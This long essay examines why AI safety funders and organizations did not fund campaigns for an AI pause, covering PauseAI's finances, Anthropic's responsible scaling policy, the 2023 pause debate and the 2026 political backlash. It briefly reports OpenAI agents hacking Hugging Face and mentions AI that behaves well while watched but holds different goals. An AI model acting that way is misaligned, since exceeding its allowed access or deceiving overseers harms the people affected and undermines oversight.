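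Labs and nonprofits hire the researchers that the MATS fellowship trains, so a funder can count the program's successes. The effects of a protest campaign are much harder to measure. Open Philanthropy might have preferred MATS for that reason, because it thought research more useful than protest, or because the labs would welcome the project. The grants are consistent with all three motives.

Lack of money also caused some of PauseAI's weaknesses. It could pay for only two contractors during its first years, and it built its membership records, participation counts and executive team only after that. With an early grant of the size that MATS received, it might have built them in 2024. A funder who turned PauseAI down in 2026 for being disorganized would partly have been judging the effects of earlier refusals. Lack of money does not explain the chants, which PauseAI could have changed at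 no cost.

PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, says he is more than 80 percent confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement in under two years. He wrote this while asking for donations, but a large funder could have tested his claim with little effect on its other work, since ten times PauseAI's average income is about $2 million a year.

### Groups that did not march

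If funders wanted a pause and objected only to protests, they would likely have given more to groups with quieter methods. The Center for AI Policy used a conventional form of advocacy, lobbying Congress for AI safety laws. It closed in 2025 after its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, said publicly that the usual donors would not pay for it to continue.

The center's closure is evidence against the idea that funders wanted only a respectable style. But the center worked mostly on domestic regulation, so its closure is weaker evidence about funders' views on a pause than about their willingness to pay for lobbying of any kind. Green-Lowe, like Elmore, was also the one refused funding, and the donors may have liked his aims but thought his organization was ineffective.

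The Tarbell Center, the journalism group, had no such trouble. Coefficient Giving funded it heavily, so the funder was clearly willing to pay for work that reaches the public. Coefficient Giving also did not insist on obvious results. In a review on Manifund's page, Zvi Mowshowitz rated the center's need for funds as high but was not sure that AI journalism needed more investment. The important difference from PauseAI may be that reporters do not demand a policy, so a funder can pay for journalism about AI without asking the labs to stop anything.

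The Tarbell Center's other donors make this harder to blame on lab ties. Manifund also lists $2.1 million from Tallinn, who had already shown he was willing to oppose the labs' plans. That is about three and a half times as much as PauseAI has received from all its donors since 2023. The Future of Life Institute, the most committed to a pause of these three funders, gave the center $150,000, which is less than its 2026 grant to PauseAI US. It is the only one of the three known to have given a PauseAI group more than it gave the center.

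By the autumn of 2026, plenty of AI safety money was going into politics. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported on the surge that October. Two days later, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described AI safety PACs, committees that raise money to influence elections, as a major funding force in that year's midterms. Their opponent, Leading the Future, had started with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, but reported no new donations for the third quarter.

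US law bars charities from paying for election campaigns, so the PAC money did not come from foundation grants that could have gone to PauseAI. The individual donors who gave it could have funded PauseAI instead, but they backed candidates who might regulate AI. This suggests that by 2026 pause campaigns were losing funding to other kinds of advocacy as well as to research.

### A survey of grassroots groups

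*AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) makes the fullest case that donors neglected this work. Vael Gates and an anonymous co-author published it on November 25, 2026, as a roundup of groups trying to organize the public around AI safety. Gates considers grassroots groups "very underfunded" compared with the rest of the field, whether they are charities, which can do only limited lobbying, or US nonprofits that can lobby freely but cannot offer donors a tax deduction.

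The groups wrote most of their own entries, and nobody independently checked their claims. The survey is therefore much better evidence of what these groups say they do than of how well they do it. Gates also has a personal connection to the subject, having led Humans in Control until August 2026, and presents many of the views in the survey as lightly held.

A group is underfunded if another dollar would do more good there than elsewhere, and the budgets don't show whether that is true. Gates argues that donors should think in weeks, not months, because the chance to slow AI down will probably be short and it takes time to move money and turn it into results. Gates also thinks that a lack of money makes groups timid, so they fail to act when they could achieve a lot. Neither argument will persuade someone who doubts that public pressure can slow AI.

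Gates adds that nobody is funding grassroots work and that few people know this. If that is right, some donors may not have given because they assumed a larger funder was already paying. Pause campaigns could then have lacked money even if nobody opposed a pause or worried about a lab. This cannot explain Open Philanthropy's decision, because it was the larger funder and Elmore had asked it about pause work in 2023.

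## Did safety organizations doubt that a pause would help?

In his October 2023 essay on pausing, Holden Karnofsky wrote that if it were all up to him, the world would stop AI development immediately. He spent much of the essay explaining why he was not campaigning for that. His wife is Anthropic's president, so critics have reason to wonder why he didn't campaign for what he wanted. But people with no stake in Anthropic gave several of the same reasons he did, some of which are hard to answer.

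### Karnofsky's reasons for not campaigning

Karnofsky put the risk of a world run by AI with the wrong goals at between 10 and 90 percent if people built sufficiently advanced AI soon, in roughly the way they were going about it. His ideal pause was stricter than the one in the March 2023 open letter. It would be global and backed by regulation, and it would stop general improvements to the most capable models, production of the chips most useful for training them, and research into more efficient algorithms. Development would resume when people knew how to go a little further with negligible risk, then stop again before the risk grew. He thought this cycle could plausibly last for decades.

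He had changed his mind over the previous few years, partly because models had become good enough for safety researchers to learn a great deal from them, and partly because he could no longer rule out that a somewhat larger model would be catastrophic.

Karnofsky feared that a campaign for this pause would produce only a partial one. Some countries might stop, and researchers might move to others that hadn't. A law might ban large training runs but leave companies free to improve chips and algorithms. Loose rules might restrain only the developers who already worried about safety. If such a pause collapsed, he expected progress to be much faster than if nobody had paused, and people might conclude that the campaigners had raised a false alarm.

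He thought some imperfect pauses would probably be good, such as a US law banning training runs above the current size until scientists could put limits on the risk, provided the public broadly supported it. He thought this would be true even if other countries had not joined and the law did not cover chips. A badly enforced pause by executive order that was likely to end with the next change of government seemed bad to him. He had little confidence in either judgment. The law he described is fairly close to what pause campaigners wanted from the US government, so he disagreed with them less about the policy than about what campaigning for it would achieve.

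Karnofsky added in a footnote that at least someone should be trying to campaign for a pause, partly to find out whether the public could be mobilized. A funder who agreed could have paid for a small campaign as an experiment. But according to Holly Elmore, Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky no longer ran, would not explore the idea.

Karnofsky put his own effort into responsible scaling policies, which he had helped METR develop. Under such a policy, a lab names in advance the safeguards each dangerous ability would require, and delays a model if they are not ready. He thought people who disagreed about the danger could all accept this, because someone who believes catastrophic AI is decades away gives up little by promising to stop if it appears. He hoped the policies would build agreement that some conditions justify a pause, and give regulators something to copy. He also wrote that the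 policies were not enough without regulation, which should almost certainly be stricter.

### What became of responsible scaling policies

Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

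Anthropic dropped the promise on February 24, 2026. Version 3.0 of the policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It sets public safety goals, on which Anthropic will grade its own progress, and calls for a report every three to six months on the risks from the company's models.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the original policy had produced mixed results. It said the policy had pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It also said that other labs had adopted similar frameworks, and that California, New York and the European Union now required developers to publish their own.

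But the thresholds were much harder to apply than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. Those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available by the time slower laboratory studies finished. Governments had also acted slowly and were prioritizing competitiveness and growth. At its highest levels, the old policy might have required security that no company could achieve without government help.

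This is a serious problem for the idea that a conditional pause is the sensible compromise, because such a pause works only if people can tell when its condition has been met. Anthropic handled the uncertainty by adding the safeguards anyway, which it could manage at that level. But its evidence was too weak to persuade anyone else to act, and persuading others had been a large part of the plan.

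By then Karnofsky worked for Anthropic and had led the drafting of the new version. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. He said a voluntary pause had never been a core goal. METR's original description of these policies had suggested an escape clause that would let a company continue if its rivals did, as long as it admitted that its work was no longer safe.

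His 2023 essay supports this account, because it presented the policies as a route to consensus and regulation. But others at Anthropic seem to have promised more. One critic replied that the company's employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic, so it could not back out later.

The same critic thought the whole field had made the wrong choice in 2023. Some people had wanted to tell governments that AI was already advancing too fast. Others preferred to build tests for dangerous abilities and get companies and governments to commit to acting on the results. The critic roughly estimated that 60 percent of the field's talent and funding shifted to the testing plan. Another participant thought this overstated the shift, since groups such as Redwood Research had kept working on preventing AI from acting against its makers' intentions. Someone else conceded that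 the critic's view of responsible scaling policies had "aged better" than their own.

Karnofsky agreed that some of the founding hopes for the policies now looked untenable, but he thought events counted even more heavily against "pause now" movements because governments had shown so little will to slow AI. The critic replied that political support for a slowdown was about as high as they had expected, or slightly higher. Neither could cite results from a well-funded pause campaign, because no large funder had paid for one.

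Another reader questioned whether regulators had been so timid. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers should proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, which looks a lot like a conditional pause. In practice, though, developers make much of that judgment using their own safety frameworks.

Some critics, including Simeon Campos and Oliver Habryka, had been skeptical of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky said in 2026 that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. In the discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a reader reasonably asked where Yudkowsky had previously called it empty.

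Stan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* that Anthropic was calling for a coordinated industry slowdown within four months of dropping its own promise. The two decisions are consistent if a company stopping alone achieves nothing. But a company that preferred not to stop alone could have made the same decisions out of self-interest, so they are weak evidence that Anthropic sincerely doubted a solo pause would help.

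### The 2023 pause debate

In September 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organized a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, about whether to push for a pause (*AI Pause Debate*, 2023). According to *Pause For Thought* (Alexander, 2023), a summary published the following month, the participants thought AI was dangerous, but the organizers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause. Many participants had signed the open letter that asked for one, but mostly to show support for some other version of the idea.

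One objection was that the least careful developers would carry on. The companies most worried about safety are the most likely to honor a voluntary pause. While they wait, less worried rivals catch up and may end up with the most powerful models. A law could force every company in a country to stop, but Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who did not work for any of the leading labs, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that illegal projects would start and that the least cautious researchers would work remotely for labs abroad. Belrose also expected companies to find loopholes, such as training smaller models that used their size more efficiently.

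A reader accused Belrose of attacking a straw man, because pause advocates wanted many countries to act together. She answered that nobody could assume a temporary national pause would become global, so it was fair to debate what would happen if it stayed national. This is a good argument against starting with one country, but it does not apply to a pause that begins only when the main powers have agreed.

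The arms-race objection applies the same reasoning to states. Suppose an American lab is 12 months ahead of its Chinese rivals and stops for six. Its lead could fall to six months, leaving less time for safety work later, when the systems are more dangerous. Pause advocates reply that the rivals partly depend on copying American research. If the rivals advanced at half their usual speed during the pause, they would gain only three months, and the lead would fall to nine. The pause would then slow both sides but still shrink the lead, so whether it is worth doing depends on how much people value time now compared with time later.

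Belrose opposed even a global pause, because she thought enforcing one would take so much centralized power that it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny. David Manheim, who wanted a pause until governments had set up a regulator, pointed to the bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning, which had worked without a world government. Alexander thought fear of a world dictatorship was silly, because when treaties fail, it is usually because countries ignore them or refuse to sign.

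Belrose also objected that a pause would deprive safety researchers of the models they need. Researchers find out whether a method works by trying it on a real system, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. If the law allowed nothing stronger than GPT-4, they could not learn how their methods worked on stronger systems. She thought there had already been something like a pause before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on and, in her view, much of their theorizing produced nothing useful.

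Others disputed her account of the history. Daniel Filan argued that some of the early theory had held up. Steven Byrnes and others doubted that making a chatbot polite showed much progress, since an AI could learn to behave well in front of people while having different goals. Karnofsky, who also cared about what researchers could learn from models, thought the models of 2023 already gave them a huge amount to study. The objection is also much weaker now than it was then, because a pause beginning today would leave researchers with systems far more capable than GPT-4.

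### Compute overhang

Belrose and Alexander worried about compute overhang, which is computing power that builds up unused during a pause and could allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends.

If the computing power available for a single training run doubles every year, developers who don't pause can use twice as much after one year and four times as much after two. They can study the intermediate model and fix some of its faults before building the next. If they instead stop training larger models for two years while chips keep improving, they can go straight to a fourfold increase when the pause ends. The larger model may arrive no later than it would have without the pause, but developers will have skipped the intermediate model, in which they might have found a danger while it was still manageable.

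The size of the jump depends on how fast computing power grows. Belrose assumed that chip performance per dollar would double every two and a half years. At that rate, a ten-year pause would allow a 16-fold jump, and a two-year pause about a 1.7-fold jump. Her figure doesn't account for buying more chips, so the real jump could be larger.

Limits on chips would shrink the overhang. In the example with yearly doubling, if an agreement slowed the doubling of computing power to once every two years, the jump after a two-year pause would be twofold. If the agreement froze the available computing power, no hardware overhang would build up. This is why Karnofsky included chip production in his ideal pause. Even without a limit, a pause might reduce demand for new AI chips, and companies would then probably build fewer of them.

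But limiting chips would be much harder politically than limiting training. One reader of Karnofsky's essay thought a hardware pause lasting more than ten years would effectively dismantle companies like the chip designer Nvidia, and that the public would not accept the loss of jobs and savings. Someone else replied that the damage would depend on the details and requiring chips with built-in monitoring could even help existing manufacturers keep their lead.

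Governments could also end a pause gradually. If they let the permitted size of training runs double every six months after a two-year pause, while the available computing power kept doubling every year, developers would need another two years to catch up with the available computing power. They would still build intermediate models, but twice as fast as usual. Belrose accepted that a gradual end would help but doubted that politicians would manage it carefully.

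Overhang is a real weakness of a short pause that covers only training, so Elmore is too quick to dismiss it as one more excuse that people make for the industry. But it is a poor reason to reject a long pause that covers chips. Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal, which covered both training and chips, was partly an answer to this kind of problem.

### The dispute over Carl Shulman

Effective altruists arguing with Elmore cited Carl Shulman, a researcher influential in the movement, as an opponent of a pause. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on large global problems, Shulman explained why he supported the one-sentence warning about extinction but not the pause letter.

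He thought a pause would be most valuable once AI was doing much of the work of improving AI, when having two years instead of two months for safety work could make an enormous difference. If the most cautious companies or countries paused earlier on their own, they might use up their lead and be unable to pause later, when it would matter more. He told the interviewer that he might think differently about a binding agreement among all the great powers, which seemed to him much more suitable.

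Elmore later wrote that people were misrepresenting Shulman, and that he had messaged her to say he meant unilateral pauses would be bad. Another effective altruist quoted the interview to her and concluded that Shulman might support a universal pause but would rather have it later.

In the comments on a separate post, Shulman said his remarks had been about the 2023 letter, which was global in name but in practice applied only to the leading American lab. He told Elmore that campaigners' full request should be an international agreement, with governments regulating their own companies to match. She replied that this made more sense, since PauseAI's proposed pause was international. A reader pointed out that PauseAI's website also said individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now." Elmore said this described a moral duty, and that she personally thought a pause by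 the United States alone would also make the world safer.

Elmore was right that Shulman did not reject the kind of treaty her group wanted, and her opponent was right that Shulman favored a later pause over an early one in the interview. Anyone who cited Shulman as a reason to oppose all pause advocacy left out his exception for an international agreement, which was the main demand of both PauseAI groups.

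### What surveys found

The best-known poll on the subject appeared in *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, which Denkenberger (2025) posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on August 9, 2025. Readers could place themselves on a scale of 21 positions, from subsidizing superintelligence to never building general AI. The big-picture question got 39 votes.

| Position | Share | Approximate votes |
|---|---|---|
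| Never build general AI | 13% | 5 |
| Pause now in some form | 26% | 10 |
| Pause at a stated event or threshold | 21% | 8 |
| Some other regulation | 31% | 12 |
| Neutral | 5% | 2 |
| Speed up AI in a safer US lab | 5% | 2 |

About 15 of the 39 voters wanted AI stopped or paused at once. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could easily be anywhere from 23 to 54 percent. But readers chose whether to vote, and Denkenberger warned that the bias could be large. Some voters may have picked a point between positions they liked. One said afterwards that they would also support some of the conditional pauses further along the scale.

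Denkenberger ran a companion poll on LessWrong, a forum with many readers in AI safety. About 30 people took part, and they could vote on each option separately. *Poll on De/Accelerating AI* reports that the most popular option was to pause now if the pause was global, while a pause by one country got almost no support. These voters apparently accepted the arms-race objection to a pause by one country but still wanted a global one.

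The voters were also fairly relaxed about lab ties. Of the 27 people who answered a second question on the Effective Altruism Forum, between 67 and 74 percent thought it acceptable to work at an AI lab in some role. About half of those thought jobs making the models more capable were acceptable too. Ordinary members could evidently favor a pause or strict regulation and still accept people working at the companies concerned.

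In October 2025 a critic complained in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* that most of effective altruism's money, power and influence favored racing to superintelligence "safely." Denkenberger cited the poll in reply, but acknowledged that typical forum users might not represent the people with the money.

If members favor a pause more than funders do, funders were not simply following the movement's opinion, but the gap would not show why they differed. Grantmakers may know more about how governments work, or may spend more time with people from the labs. They may also want a pause as much as members do but think other projects are a better use of money. Nobody has asked the main funders the same question, and a 2025 poll is weak evidence of what members wanted in 2023.

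The nearest thing to a poll of leaders is a February 2026 survey of 59 attendees at an invitation-only summit on existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future by 2100 was 25 percent. Advocacy and policy were among the areas they most wanted to expand, while only 15 percent picked technical safety research. The published results include no question about a pause, but one respondent wrote that a slowdown or pause should have been a separate category and deserved much more effort.

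### Would they have reached the same view without the ties?

People's ties can help shape reasons they sincerely hold. Someone who likes and trusts a lab's staff may look harder for flaws in a pause than in an alternative the lab prefers. One check is whether they held both policies to the same standard.

Responsible scaling policies had some of the faults that Karnofsky saw in a partial pause. They could restrain careful companies while careless ones went ahead, and they could make governments think the problem was under control. Karnofsky acknowledged in 2023 that governments might treat them as a substitute for regulation, but he thought the risk was low and worth taking. The escape clause dealt with careless competitors, but only by letting a company continue when a pause would hurt it most. Karnofsky seems to have judged these policies more generously than a partial pause, though he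 had a legitimate reason to, since a failed company policy would do less damage than a failed pause that ended in a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

The order of events doesn't settle the matter. Katja Grace heard the arms-race argument in 2022, before PauseAI or the open letter existed, so people did not invent it to avoid supporting them. The belief that researchers should learn from real systems goes back to at least 2015, before Anthropic was founded. But Karnofsky married into the field's leadership in 2017, six years before he published his reasons for not campaigning. That tie clearly did not stop him from later coming to believe that a pause would be best, or from saying so, but it might have made him less willing to campaign.

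The most useful comparison would be with people who saw the risk much as Karnofsky did but had no ties to the labs. Belrose is a poor match because she was far more optimistic. She argued that researchers can inspect and adjust everything inside an AI system, which they cannot do with a human brain, and that this makes its behavior much easier to correct. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are a poor match because they were more pessimistic than Karnofsky. They thought disaster so likely without a halt that they preferred even a flawed one to carrying on. Manheim concluded from the debate that the participants disagreed mainly about what would happen, not about values, and that the opponents of a pause were those who expected AI to be easy to align.

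Alexander comes closer. He thought AI had about a 20 percent chance of destroying the world and that short, carefully designed pauses could help a lot. He also worried that a world that never built advanced AI would face other disasters, such as engineered pandemics. But he did have social ties, since he wrote the post that warned against betraying friends who built AI.

Manheim, who was also worried about AI, supported a pause to give regulators time to prepare. Denkenberger thought a pause could be worthwhile if AI progress became much faster, but worried that the world might get only one chance to pause. In his example, other threats carry a 0.1 percent risk of ending civilization each year, so waiting ten years adds about one percentage point of risk. If building AI today carries a 10 percent risk, a ten-year delay is worthwhile only if it brings that below 9 percent. People equally afraid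 of AI could disagree about whether a pause would reduce the risk that much.

These few cases suggest that someone with no ties to Anthropic who shared Karnofsky's view of the danger could also have preferred a later or conditional pause. An anonymous researcher at a major lab argued for conditional pauses in the same debate, so people inside and outside the labs reached similar conclusions.

Honest doubt therefore explains quite well why some safety leaders did not sign the 2023 letter. It is a less convincing reason not to fund any work toward a pause. Most of the objections, apart from Belrose's fear of tyranny, are weaker against a global, enforceable agreement that covers chips. Anyone who rejected a pause because it would be partial had a reason to help make a better one possible, by working out how to verify a treaty or testing whether the public would support one.

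## Did fear of a political backlash hold them back?

Some people who wanted AI development to stop expected that saying so would ruin their standing with government officials. Officials might refuse to meet them or dismiss their more modest proposals along with the pause, and the AI industry would have a reason to organize against them. People with no ties to a lab could also fear this, so it could explain why some of them kept quiet.

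### The case for asking for less

In October 2023, Connor Leahy and his co-author Gabe accused colleagues of lying and described the reasoning they kept hearing when they discussed a pause with investors, politicians and members of the safety community. They wrote that too many of these people thought stopping AI would be great but infeasible, and that asking for it would make others take them less seriously on things that were feasible. According to Leahy and Gabe, these people therefore chose their words tactically while avoiding outright lies.

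One reader argued that people can honestly campaign for a second-best policy that has a better chance of passing, as long as they don't hide what they would prefer. For example, someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15. By that standard Holden Karnofsky was honest, since he wrote the same month that he would stop AI development immediately if it were up to him.

Labs also influenced which policies sounded extreme. Leahy and Gabe complained that Dario Amodei had used Anthropic's responsible scaling policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. If officials heard this from a lab, even a group with no lab ties had more reason to avoid the subject.

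In 2024 Trevor Levin gave a fuller defense of asking for less in *tlevin's Shortform*. He was probably a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, because Muehlhauser lists a Trevor among the people he hired for his team there. Campaigners often hope that a radical demand will widen the Overton window, the range of policies that people take seriously. Levin thought such a demand could also narrow it, by making its proponents and their allies look unreasonable to busy officials who rely on signs of credibility and consensus.

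Levin preferred to build on small wins, such as a US executive order that required labs to report on their most advanced models. The order gave a government office the authority and experience to collect this information, and he thought expanding such an office later would be easier than creating one. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so that gain was less secure than he had hoped.

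The argument depends on how much good a modest law would do. Suppose a pause is worth 100 points and the law is worth 10. A group that asks only for the law has a 30 percent chance of getting it. A group that demands a pause has a 2 percent chance of getting one, but the demand hurts its reputation and cuts the chance of the law to 20 percent. On average, asking only for the law is worth 3 points and demanding a pause is worth about 4. If the law is worth 30 points instead, asking only for the law is worth 9 and demanding a pause about 8.

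These numbers are invented, except for the 2 percent, which is Levin's own figure for a long shot. He thought that even people who considered small laws inadequate should usually start with them, unless they expected dangerous AI within about three years.

Others in the discussion doubted that Washington worked this way. Someone with long experience there pointed out that Congress now passes few bills, and that those it passes tend to be big. Another commenter had asked 20 to 40 policymakers outside AI safety what annoyed them about meetings. None complained of radical ideas, and the closest complaint was about visitors who did not understand why something could not happen.

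That evidence is useful, but it comes from officials who were willing to talk, and they were asked about annoying meetings rather than about whom they trust. Levin answered that radical proposals are harder to explain well and often harder to carry out. He also regularly heard people bring up "bombing datacenters," a reference to Eliezer Yudkowsky's TIME article. Some used it to make milder ideas look reasonable, and others to argue that nobody should listen to people worried about AI. Levin was unsure whether the 2023 pause letter had helped or hurt.

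### Attacks on the funders before 2026

Safety funders had reason to worry about their reputation in Washington by October 13, 2023. That day, the Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Bordelon wrote that the network was pushing policymakers to prioritize the risk of an AI apocalypse, which could benefit leading AI companies with ties to it. Four days later, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. A LessWrong user later collected the series that included Bordelon's article in *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles*.

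Bordelon complained partly that safety advocates were too close to the labs. A funder worried about that charge had a reason to distance itself from the labs, and could have done so by paying for a campaign to stop them. But an organization that reporters had just accused of secretly steering Congress might also have wanted to avoid any new political campaign.

In 2025 the attacks came increasingly from the right. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* returned to the fellows, reporting that the Horizon Institute, which places them, received $2.9 million in initial funding from Open Philanthropy. That October David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a strategy of "regulatory capture," meaning that it sought rules that would favor it over competitors. He said the strategy was "based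 on fear-mongering," as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, took Sacks to be dismissing the whole AI safety conversation as one company's commercial tactic.

The next month, Sacks blamed Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" for Americans' distrust of AI, according to Fortune (2025). The funder replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing AI's risks and realizing its benefits.

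Anthropic had not called for a slowdown at that point, and according to Holly Elmore, Open Philanthropy had refused even to explore a pause. Both were attacked anyway. Moderate proposals also drew opposition. One participant in a later argument about strategy thought that California's SB 1047, which would have let the labs keep building, might have helped turn Ted Cruz and JD Vance against AI regulation. Open Philanthropy's caution may still have delayed the attacks or made them milder, and nobody knows how Sacks would have treated a funder that had spent two years paying for protests.

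### What the donors would not pay for

Open Philanthropy's staff recommended grants, but most of the money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several small areas, which together had received less than 5 percent of its yearly giving. It also declined to enter others, such as research on whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. Moskovitz worried that this research would make people associate AI safety with the Terminator films.

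He said the cuts fell on work that combined "low conviction" with the "highest pain potential." He could not know every grantee but felt responsible for all of them, and part of his concern was for his reputation. The areas people identified at the time included the welfare of wild animals and shrimp, but nobody mentioned pause campaigns.

Moskovitz also described "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work," which he gave as an example of a burden he accepted because he believed in the work. So fear of retribution alone did not stop him. It would have stopped him from funding a pause only if he also doubted that a pause campaign was worth the trouble, which makes it hard to separate political fear from honest doubt in his case.

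Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks the donors' caution went much further. In the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he said Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation sometime between the middle of 2023 and early 2024. After that, Habryka said, it had to be obvious that even a good project posed little risk to the donor's reputation, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. If he is right about the date, the change came too late to explain anyone's silence about the March 2023 letter.

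Habryka had made a similar charge on LessWrong. He wrote that grantees concerned with the long-term future could not say weird or controversial things, annoy any potential allies of Open Philanthropy, or strain Moskovitz's relationships. He believed nobody would state these rules and that people who failed to take the hint would gradually lose their funding. He warned that he was partly speculating about an organization that was careful with its words. The funder had also stopped supporting his own organization, which gave him a grievance.

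Another participant had seen Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain several attempts to explain the dangers of AI plainly to policymakers. This person expected the funder to answer that the messengers were too inexperienced and might do harm. The participant also thought the problem had become less severe over time.

A grantee that must not annoy its funder's allies may be protecting relations with Democrats, officials or labs. Habryka thought grantees could safely criticize OpenAI by then, because Open Philanthropy's relations with it had collapsed after the company's board tried to fire Sam Altman. He thought criticizing Anthropic was slightly risky, particularly for anyone who told the company to stop, as pause campaigners do. But Habryka, who was not sympathetic to the funder, did not think its worry about reputation did the most damage where labs were involved. He attributed its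 reluctance to fund conservative work to Moskovitz's involvement in the Democratic Party, not to a conflict of interest.

Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog in November 2024, gave the funder's side. He acknowledged that Good Ventures would not fund some right-of-center advocacy. He also wrote that frontier AI companies were creating enormous risks and were criticized too rarely, and that groups funded on Open Philanthropy's advice regularly proposed policies that nearly all of these companies seemed to oppose. He added that outsiders' guesses about why Open Philanthropy had turned something down were mostly wrong.

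When some readers doubted that grantees often criticized the AI companies, Muehlhauser posted a colleague's list of examples. Habryka noticed that it included writers at a publication the funder had never supported, and Muehlhauser conceded the mistake. Even a correct list would show only that grantees could criticize the companies, not that they could call for the companies to stop.

Muehlhauser also explained that most of the AI money had gone to training people and to basic research rather than to advocacy for specific measures, because his team was so uncertain about the risks and how to reduce them. That uncertainty would be a reason not to back a pause campaign even without political concerns. In October 2025 Good Ventures said it would consider a wider range of conservative AI policy work, so it was willing to relax at least one of its political limits.

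These accounts show that Moskovitz cared about his reputation and that his preferences restricted grants. But the limits he or Muehlhauser confirmed were on party politics and unusual research, so they do not establish why Open Philanthropy turned Elmore away.

### The backlash of 2026

The organized opposition that people had feared arrived in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew huge attention to the dangers of AI. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 Twitter posts from dozens of accounts that attacked people who warned about AI. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult," some connected AI safety to the "woke left," and others attacked METR. All nine had existed for some time but surged just after the resignation.

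Johnston found that much of the activity came from accounts connected to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House. They included Leading the Future and its backer Andreessen Horowitz. The White House shared a post from a Pentagon account calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism," and around the same time Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX."

Johnston, who sympathizes with the people under attack, makes a good case that industry figures amplified the attacks but a weaker case that they coordinated them. We would also expect a surge on the same day if many people reacted separately to the same news. Some of the busiest critics had no known connection to the industry, and a few were on the left and dismissed the fears as industry hype. Johnston also began by searching for hostile posts, so we can't tell from his numbers how common hostility was.

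Hostile articles followed the same pattern. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (Foundation for Freedom Online, 2026), published on September 21, compared safety groups to people who had tried to police speech on social media and singled out METR as Anthropic's favorite evaluator. On October 29, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published in the Stanford Review, alleged that effective altruists had planned in advance to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown.

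Wang's evidence is mostly people's former jobs, political donations and accounts on an online forum, which show that these people knew each other or had similar views. He also describes the lab employees' July statement as a call for the government to slow AI, but the employees had asked for help building the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Both articles are good evidence that a backlash existed, but they are unreliable about the groups they attack.

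METR had not campaigned for a pause. It was a target because it worked closely with Anthropic and other labs, and because Amodei had recently published an essay on slowing frontier development. A group that had kept quiet about a pause to protect its reputation could therefore be attacked anyway, partly for its ties to labs.

It is hard to tell from this what an earlier demand for a pause would have provoked. The calls that set off the backlash came from lab leaders and employees, who attract far more attention than a safety nonprofit. The industry had also started organizing before those calls. By the spring, Leading the Future had reported raising more than $75 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. So safety groups' restraint in earlier years did not prevent a well-funded opposition from forming.

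Some officials in Washington remained receptive to AI safety concerns. On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of another AI bill the same day. In September, while the White House was sharing attacks on safety advocates, Johnston saw many lawmakers begin to call for regulation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's radical demand to shut down frontier development worldwide evidently had not kept Senator Bernie Sanders from visiting its offices that February.

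### The attack on Sam Altman

Leaders of safety groups could also fear that strong language would lead to violence and that the public would blame them for it. Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives.

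According to Transformer, he had posted 34 messages over about two years on PauseAI's public chat server, under a name taken from the fictional war against thinking machines in *Dune*. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack" and all violence, intimidation and harassment. Posting on an open server does not make him a member or show that the group encouraged him, but his posts still allowed opponents to link calls for a pause with attempted murder.

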